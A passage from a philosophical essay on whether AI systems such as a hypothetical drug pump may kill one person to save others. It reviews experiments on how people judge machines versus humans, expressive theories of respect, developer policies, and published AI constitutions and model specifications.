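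A simpler explanation is that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by outcomes. Researchers drew this conclusion from more than 80 experiments, described in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). Someone who judges machines mainly by outcomes will want the robot to save the four, even if they have never thought about contempt.

Other researchers have not always found the same pattern. The summary that describes the 2015 results also cites a study by Komatsu and colleagues in which people judged robots and humans similarly. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* lists several studies in which people wanted human drivers and autonomous vehicles to make similar choices in road accidents. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports a trolley experiment by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues in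 which participants blamed an AI system more than a human whichever option it chose. People's judgments of robots also depend on more than the number of lives saved. Across the eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (3,752 participants), people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who were to blame for the accident.

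In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz studied a military dilemma in which a strike would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Across three studies, they found that people applied the same norms to artificial agents as to humans but blamed them differently. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* recounts that their participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, a human who acted drew more blame than one who did not. Perhaps people expect a pilot to carry out a mission. If so, the human's role matters at least as much as whether they act.

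The wording of a story can also affect people's judgments. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, a 2025 study, found that when the stories used mental-state language, people held a human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed that language and clarified their question, participants attributed more intention and praise for good consequences, to both humans and robots. So an experimenter who writes that a robot "wanted" something may prompt participants to judge it as if it had a mind.

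People also object to machines making such decisions at all. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this in nine studies that included medical and military choices, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. People can object to this and still expect a robot to save the larger number. For example, a relative of the patient might think that the pump, once in charge, should save as many people as it could, and still be furious that the hospital had put it in charge.

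### Being on the receiving end

Most of these participants judged what happened to somebody else, but people who imagine or remember being judged by a machine often complain about how it treated them. In the interviews for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), one participant considered an employee whom a system had automatically rejected for promotion, and said sarcastically, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Another complained that there was no sense of negotiation.

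In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) measured this complaint by surveying 197 Americans who had recently had a job interview with either an AI interviewer or a person over Zoom. On a five-point scale, ratings of respectful treatment averaged 3.91 for the AI interviews and 4.61 for the human ones. People also thought the AI interviews were more biased, but the gap in respect remained after adjusting for perceived bias, whereas the gap in perceived bias disappeared after adjusting for respect. Because the two groups might have differed in other ways, a second study recruited 195 people who had faced both kinds of evaluator in the same hiring process and randomly assigned them to recall one or the other. Respect ratings averaged 3.80 for the AI evaluators and 4.30 for the human ones.

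Chun and colleagues attribute the gap to a feeling that the machine does not properly consider individual characteristics, which resembles Nagel's complaint about treating a person bureaucratically, without addressing them as a subject. But 3.91 out of 5 is a fairly good score. The typical candidate thought the AI interview was less respectful than a human one, which is a much milder judgment than thinking it contemptuous.

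Hospitals produce a more complicated result. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked 478 North Americans to imagine that a health professional or an AI app either diagnosed them or decided whether they got a kidney or a ventilator. One set of questions asked about dehumanisation, including whether the decision-maker treated them as an object. When the decision was about a kidney or ventilator, the averages on a five-point scale were:

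| Decision | Human | AI app |
|---|---|---|
| Patient gets the kidney or ventilator | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Patient does not get it | 3.01 | 3.52 |

Even an app that gave people what they needed scored higher for dehumanisation than a human who refused them. But in the cases about allocating a kidney or ventilator, ratings of dignified and respectful treatment depended on whether the patient got it, and did not differ significantly between human and app decisions. In the diagnostic cases, people did feel that the human treated them with more dignity. People can therefore feel more like objects without feeling more disrespected, and an expressive theorist who treats the two reactions as the same will misread the evidence.

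People can find a machine's refusal easier to accept than a person's. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people, who saw an unfavourable workplace decision as fairer when it came from an AI system than from a person, largely because the system seemed unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened the effect. Rotterdam School of Management describes ten studies in which customers reacted less warmly to a company when an algorithm rather than an employee had accepted their application. It mattered less who had rejected them. These results suggest that people may not take a machine's decision as much of a compliment or an insult.

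More recent work on AI-written messages complicates this, because a message can seem less respectful once people learn that AI wrote it. In *The illusion of empathy* (2025), participants rated messages for occasions such as a birth or a terminal illness, before and after learning who wrote them. Ratings for respect fell from 4.42 to 3.40 in the group told that AI had written the message, but only from 4.42 to 4.22 in the group told that a friend had. Each group had about 40 people, who rated the same message twice and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Still, the fall in the AI group is large, and clumsy wording cannot explain it because the wording did not change.

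This extends the older findings about scoring programs to machines that produce fluent, apparently kind language, and suggests that politeness alone will not make a machine's conduct seem respectful. Greater autonomy might change people's reactions, though. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies on driving, medical and military decisions and found that blame depended on whether an agent broke a norm, not on whether it was human. They suggest that people hold machines to human standards once they see them as autonomous. If so, people's milder outrage at hiring algorithms may not extend to AI agents that seem to act for themselves.

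### Feeling insulted and being insulted

Suppose an applicant feels insulted by a curt rejection because she assumes a program discarded her application in a second. In fact, a manager spent an hour on it and is bad at writing letters. Her hurt is real, but nobody has treated her with contempt. Conversely, homeless patients may never find out that a hospital's ranking system gives their lives almost no weight. Reinhardt's *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* draws on the philosopher Deborah Hellman's view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, whether or not they see it that way.

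The experiments therefore cannot establish that a machine, or anyone behind it, has shown people contempt. Even if researchers described the fatal dose and every participant called it an insult to the patient, some might say so only because they already thought the killing wrong. Their answers would then give the expressive account no independent support.

Evidence about feelings can still change what people express later. In Anderson and Pildes's example, a foreign visitor has an excuse for not shaking hands only until somebody explains the custom. Similarly, a hospital that learned its patients felt like objects, and did not care, would show them a disregard it had not shown before.

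### How much should public hostility count?

Sparrow's main evidence of widespread revulsion at robots that kill is a 2013 survey in which 39% of respondents strongly opposed weapons that choose and fire on targets without a human in the loop, and another 16% somewhat opposed them. A 2022 reply in Frontiers in Big Data, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, points out that respondents were not asked why. Some opponents may have been pacifists or doubted that the technology would work.

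In a 2021 survey by Human Rights Watch, about 42% of respondents strongly opposed autonomous weapons and 19% somewhat opposed them. Two-thirds of these opponents, or about 40% of everyone surveyed, said that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". The reply treats this as weak evidence of revulsion. It is even weaker evidence that people perceive an insult, since someone might draw the same line because nobody would be responsible for the deaths.

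The reply then accepts Sparrow's claim that people feel revulsion, and considers how much weight this should have. Jenkins and Purves had been quick to dismiss public attitudes that lack a sound moral basis. The reply agrees that some of these attitudes should be dismissed. If a nation at war asked that only soldiers of northern European descent be sent to kill its people, the request would deserve no weight. But suppose the nation believed that copper contaminates the soul, and asked its enemies not to use copper in their ammunition. If other ammunition worked just as well, the enemies would have some reason to agree, even if the belief were only a superstition.

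But this reason is easy to override. In a society where touching a stranger with the left hand is disrespectful, a rescuer should still use both hands to pull a woman from a burning car. The reply explains this by distinguishing symbolic respect, which people show by following conventions, from the deeper respect for persons on which many moral duties rest. Saving lives often matters more than symbolic respect because it is also a way of respecting persons.

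Sparrow could object that this reply emphasises the message that breaking a convention sends to those who hold it, namely that their feelings don't matter, while his main concern is the person the robot kills. Swear words are insulting only by convention, yet someone who swears at a waiter wrongs the waiter, not everyone who shares the convention. The objection identifies the right victim, but it doesn't make the reason much stronger, because the woman in the car is also directly affected when the rescuer touches her with his left hand.

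An objection to the pump that relied only on public revulsion at machines that kill would have the same weakness, because the hospital could meet it by having a nurse give the patient the fatal dose.

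## If the meaning lies in the developer's policy, what may the policy say?

A nurse who gave the fatal dose on the hospital's orders would be following the same rule as the pump. If the pump can't express anything, an expressive theorist has to ask what the people who adopted the rule expressed. Here, a *policy* is a general instruction or trained disposition, chosen by a developer, that determines how an AI system acts in many cases.

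### How can an organisation express an attitude?

In Anderson and Pildes's example, a law expresses contempt for black citizens even if no lawmaker feels any. A company's rule could also express contempt, even though companies have no feelings, because the rule determines which facts about people the company will treat as reasons.

Imagine a housing company that answers every complaint within a week, except those from one poor estate, which its staff may throw away. The manager who drafted the exception wanted to save money, the directors approved it without reading it, and the clerk who opens the letters feels sorry for the tenants. The company still treats these complaints as no reason to act, and so denies the tenants' standing.

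The company's rule is often harder to identify with an AI system. Suppose a pump kills a patient to save five hostages. If its developer wrote an instruction to do this, somebody chose the words and others had a chance to object, so the instruction is good evidence of what the company is willing to do to patients. Publishing such instructions also helps outsiders. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) discusses the document he helped write for Claude, his employer Anthropic's AI system, and notes, speaking only for himself, that a public document lets people see "what's a bug and what's a feature".

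A written rule can also mislead. In Anderson and Pildes's example, a judge calls a crime horrific and then releases the criminal. A developer could similarly promise never to sacrifice patients, but train the pump by rewarding it for the total number of survivors.

Perhaps the pump picked up the disposition from examples, without anyone writing an instruction. Carlsmith thinks documents like *Claude's Constitution* matter more for creating and grading training data than as instructions to the model, and training does not always produce what the document describes. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but adds that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it.

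A disposition that nobody intended is poor evidence of contempt. It matters more whether the developer looked for it and what he did if he found it. A company that discovers its pump will kill some patients to save a larger number, and sells the pump anyway, has chosen that disposition just as much as if it had programmed it deliberately.

An act that nobody could have foreseen is even weaker evidence of the company's policy, and the company's response may be better evidence than the act itself. If the company is pleased that five people survived and leaves the software unchanged, it has adopted the accidental behavior as its policy.

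### Six people with equal chances

Suppose a developer must choose the pump's policy before anyone knows who will be in danger. Gunmen will seize five of six townspeople at random, and the sixth will be the hospital patient whose death would stop them. Under a policy of refusal, the patient lives and the five die, so each of the six has a 5/6 chance of dying. Under a policy of sacrifice, the pump kills the patient and the five survive, so each has a 1/6 chance.

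The policy of sacrifice does not seem to show contempt for anybody. The developer has no particular victim in mind. Nagel's torturer could not justify himself to his prisoner in this way, but the developer can tell each of the six that he chose the rule because it gave *them* the best chance of living.

The policy of refusal now looks harder to defend. Someone who refuses to kill a known person can point to her when the five complain, but this developer has no such person, and each of the six can complain that his rule makes them five times as likely to die.

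But one can act in someone's interest without respecting her standing. A surgeon may not operate on a competent woman who refuses, even if the operation would cut her risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6. If the developer could easily have asked the six and didn't, he took a decision that was theirs to make. If he had no way of asking, he had to guess, and guessing that someone would prefer the smaller risk is hardly insulting. So adopting the policy of sacrifice probably shows nobody contempt if the chances are equal and the developer cannot consult the people concerned.

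Not knowing who the victim will be would not by itself excuse the developer. A man who poisons one bottle of milk in a supermarket doesn't know who will drink it, but he treats that person as if she did not matter. The developer is different because his policy improves the prospects of everyone it might kill.

This may not hold if the chances are unequal. If one of the six, Rosa, has a chance *p* of being the patient, her risk of death is 1 − *p* under refusal and *p* under sacrifice, so sacrifice improves her prospects only if *p* is less than 1/2. The table assumes that the other five share the remaining chance equally.

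| Rosa's chance of being the patient | Rosa's risk of death: refusal | Rosa's risk of death: sacrifice | Each other person's risk: refusal | Each other person's risk: sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 83% | 17% | 83% | 17% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 88% | 12% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 94% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When Rosa's chance of being the victim is 40%, everyone still gains from sacrifice, though she gains much less than the others. She could call this unfair, but the developer can still say that the policy is good for her. At 70% he can't say that, because he is more than doubling her risk of death for other people's sake. At 100% he knows who the victim will be, and adopting the policy amounts to deciding to kill her, as in the five-murders case.

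So the answer does change, but the chances change by degrees, while Humphries describes recognition respect as all-or-nothing. This is awkward for the expressive account. A denial of standing would most naturally begin at 1/2, yet a developer hardly seems to turn from respectful to contemptuous when Rosa's chance rises from 49% to 51%.

Real policies will seldom give people equal chances. Someone attached to a drug pump is far more likely to be sacrificed than a healthy person who never enters a hospital. A developer who knows this and chooses a policy of sacrifice makes sick people bear a risk for everybody else's benefit.

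### Must a machine do what a person ought to do?

Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue against what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that developers may program a machine to do a certain kind of act in a certain situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. They set aside cases of misuse. For example, if programmers build a weapon only for places without civilians and an army sends it into a town, the fault presumably lies with the army.

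Francis and Karhu first argue that programming a machine gives it a disposition, and that other people may respond to that disposition before the machine acts on it. A police department could announce that its robots will respond to any kidnapping with lethal force, which would predictably kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If this stopped kidnapping, they think the policy might well be permissible, although it seems wrong for a human operator to order such an attack when there are actual hostages.

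An expressive theorist will care a great deal about the announcement. A secret program would deter nobody and show an appalling disregard for hostages, whereas the same code protects them if everyone knows about it. Even then, a hostage could object that the department keeps the public safe by being prepared to kill her. If deterrence fails once, the robots will kill her, which no officer may do.

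The second argument concerns what programmers know. Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious and have the same disease. It will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms, each harmless to one of them and deadly to the other two. A robot can then give a drug to all three or to none. The drug kills the patient who would otherwise have survived and cures the other two.

Most people would balk at giving the drug if they knew which patient it would kill. But if nobody knows, the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and giving it seems permissible. Programmers who must make an irrevocable choice before the disease develops are in the same position, even though by the time the robot acts, people will know who will die.

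One might object that if giving the drug would be wrong whichever form the disease took, not knowing which form it is cannot make it right. Francis and Karhu reply with the example of aspirin. Delivering it for minor headaches is bound to cause a few fatal road accidents. Many people think that preventing one death matters more than curing any number of headaches, yet few of them would stop the deliveries.

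They also argue directly for giving the drug, by imagining a separate drug for each patient. Ali's drug cuts his own risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else, so a doctor should give it to him. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's drugs, and giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the single drug to everyone.

This argument helps explain why the treatment isn't contemptuous. The doctor gives each drug for the sake of the patient who takes it, and the survivors recover because of the drug's effect on their own bodies. Under a policy of sacrifice, however, the pump kills its patient for the sake of the hostages, who survive only because she dies. Someone who accepts the constraint can therefore let the robot give the drug and still forbid the pump to kill.

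Francis and Karhu allow for this. They claim only that a policy has *some* justification if it is in everyone's interest beforehand, and they mention cases in which other philosophers think this is not enough. In one, a community fits its ambulances with a system that stops them from braking for pedestrians whenever braking would kill more people on board than it would save. In another, a machine selects healthy people and kills them for their organs. The pump has a lot in common with the organ machine.

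The philosopher Johann Frick proposes a stricter test. He thinks a procedure with several stages, each involving a person's voluntary action or a machine that stands in for one, is permissible only if what happens at every stage is justifiable to each person at that time. In his example, an automatic process picks ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments, and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Frick thinks it would be wrong to start the process, even if every child would have accepted a one-in-ten risk of death for a cure.

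Francis and Karhu reply that only human decisions need justifying, so no further question arises when the machine kills. They suggest that if starting the process is wrong, it is because killing children to use their bodies is especially wrong. To support this, they imagine a button that kills ten of the children at random. Doctors then experiment on the bodies, and none of the children had objected to such experiments. Pressing the button seems no better than starting Frick's process, although nobody first picks out ten children and then has them killed.

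An expressive theorist who thinks the meaning lies in the developer's policy must agree with Francis and Karhu about when justification is due, because on her view the machine expresses nothing when it acts. She can also accept their explanation, since a doctor who regards children as material for experiments has that attitude before he knows which ten will die.

Francis and Karhu's view faces a further difficulty if somebody can still switch the machine off. It seems to imply that it is right to program the medical robot to give the drug and then right to stop it once the victim is known. One of their answers limits the claim to machines nobody can interfere with. Another compares the program to a fair lottery, whose result people may have to respect even though they would otherwise have divided things equally.

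Neither answer helps the pump's developer much. If he removes the off switch so that nobody can act on the patient's refusal, he has decided in advance that her refusal will not count, which looks more like a denial of standing than anything else he has done. The people in Francis and Karhu's lottery cannot give or withhold consent, while the pump's patient has made clear that she wants to live.

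A developer might still say that such conflicts will almost never arise. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves defend ignoring constraints in some programs partly on this ground. Francis and Karhu answer that a large company cannot treat the victims as merely hypothetical, because a conflict that is rare for each car can be very likely to occur somewhere in the fleet. If each self-driving car has a 0.01% chance of meeting a particular conflict, and the company sells 100,000 of them, the chance that no car meets it is about 0.0045%.

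Francis and Karhu suggest a possible replacement for the thesis they reject, which is that developers may give a machine any disposition that an impartial person facing the same pattern of situations could permissibly acquire. They doubt this too, because a person might be worse off for having an immoral disposition, and a machine would not be. Preston-Roedder's Jones, who will harm anyone to get the best results, has cut himself off from his neighbours, but a programmer can give a machine the same disposition without sharing it.

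### If the machine has no duties, who wronged the patient?

If violating a right always means breaching a duty, a machine without duties cannot violate the patient's rights by killing her. One response is to call the death bad luck, like a lightning strike, though a person killed by a machine that somebody built and released seems to have a stronger claim to compensation. Another response separates rights from duties. Judith Thomson held that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent, and Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be subject to a moral constraint. A developer could also design the machine to act as though it had duties. It might then behave faultlessly, but it would not understand why its choices mattered.

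An expressive theorist will usually blame whoever adopted the policy. If nobody's decision or carelessness explains the death, as with the pump's loose wire, the theorist must either accept that the patient was unlucky rather than wronged, or find a wrong that doesn't depend on expressing anything.

The machine's lack of understanding also matters when it refuses to kill. A person who had to choose between killing one and letting five die should find the choice painful, and Johnson expects Janik to mourn the bystander he kills. The pump will not be troubled either way. People might reasonably want such a choice to be made by somebody who can be troubled by it, and a hospital that dismissed this wish would show some disregard for all six, even if its pump never killed anyone.

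### What do Anthropic and OpenAI publish?

A developer can write a firm limit either as a side constraint (Nozick's term), which restricts the model's own acts, or as a goal of making certain acts rarer.

Anthropic prefers to cultivate Claude's judgement, but it also sets "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours "in which Claude should never engage". Taken literally, this wording forbids Claude to engage in such behaviour even to stop others from doing so, and it does not require Claude to reduce such behaviour in the world. Anthropic's reasons are practical. Firm rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, though they can also work badly in unanticipated situations. The constitution covers the general-access Claude models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

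OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec describes harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Although the name suggests a goal to promote, the boundaries appear to restrict the model's own acts, while the consequences guide its choices within them.

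In March 2026, before this revision, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It reasoned that if its models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. It also said it valued human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

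Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the revision left the red lines unchanged. He describes the Spec's contents as "deontological principles and rules of action", in contrast to the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. He also mentions a new note that the model should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action.

None of these reasons concerns what a model would express about a victim. OpenAI's remark about autonomy is about which instructions a model should obey, not about a bystander whose death would save others, though it may sound like an appeal to respect for persons.

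A developer can adopt a policy of refusal without believing in constraints. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) recommends absolute prohibitions for AI systems for safety reasons. If a system's goals favor killing millions of innocent people, he argues, it is far more likely that those goals have gone wrong than that its developers would want the killing. Much the same argument applies to a pump whose reasoning favors killing a patient.

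An absolute prohibition on killing also needs a limit on acceptable risk, since even driving to the supermarket carries some risk of killing. Barrington proposes that a system should estimate how seriously an act is expected to breach its duties, and round very small results to zero. In his example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, with a bullet in one of its hundred chambers. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, firing will only frighten her and save nobody. If Ronnie knows whether the loaded chamber is in position, he ought not to fire in either case. If he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he may fire.

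So even an absolute rule can treat known and unknown victims differently. But this does not help the developer who must choose a policy for the six townspeople, because he knows the pump would kill somebody, even though he does not know whom. A rule strict enough to forbid killing one known person would forbid this too.

### A model trained not to minimise violations

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (June 2026) tested how far the effects of training on an ethical theory extend beyond the training examples. It used four constitutions. Article IX of the deontological one forbids committing a violation to prevent others, on the grounds that one should keep one's own moral agency "untainted". This resembles the concern with moral purity that Nagel dismissed. Article X allows that a moderate deontologist might make exceptions in catastrophes.

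The researchers first trained a small language model only to be helpful. A larger model, guided by one of the constitutions, then criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. "Broad" training used many kinds of harmful request, while "narrow" training used only requests about harassment or only requests about illegal acts. The other constitutions were consequentialist, virtue-ethical and "subordinate", the last of which tells the model to serve and defer to humans.

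Training made the models much safer. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests in a standard safety test, compared with 6.3% for the model with broad deontological training. The researchers also asked each model whether it would say statements such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible", and used another AI system to judge which ethical theory the answers supported. The table shows how often selected models' answers supported two of the theories.

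| Training | Sided with deontology | Sided with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 63% | 61% |
| Deontological, broad | 63% | 16% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96% | 35% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94% | 60% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13% | 82% |
| Subordinate, harassment only | 79% | 60% |

Broad deontological training made the model far less utilitarian but did not increase its support for deontology. Narrow training greatly increased that support, even though the examples concerned only one kind of misconduct. But one of the subordinate models also became more deontological, so some of the increase may reflect a general tendency to talk about duty.

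These results show little about minimising violations. The training requests were for help with ordinary misconduct, such as ruining a co-worker's reputation, and all four constitutions led to a refusal in that example. The deontological answer also includes the claim that we must keep our moral agency untainted "even when others may act badly", although nobody else in the example was about to act badly. A model could learn to repeat this sentence without being trained on a case where breaking a rule would prevent more breaches. None of the sample test statements in the paper describes such a case either, and a model that agrees with a statement may not act on it.

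The researchers also did not train a model on the deontological constitution without Article IX, so they cannot tell what that article contributed. A more direct test would compare models trained with and without it by putting each in control of a patient's pump in a simulation where the patient refuses to die to save five hostages.
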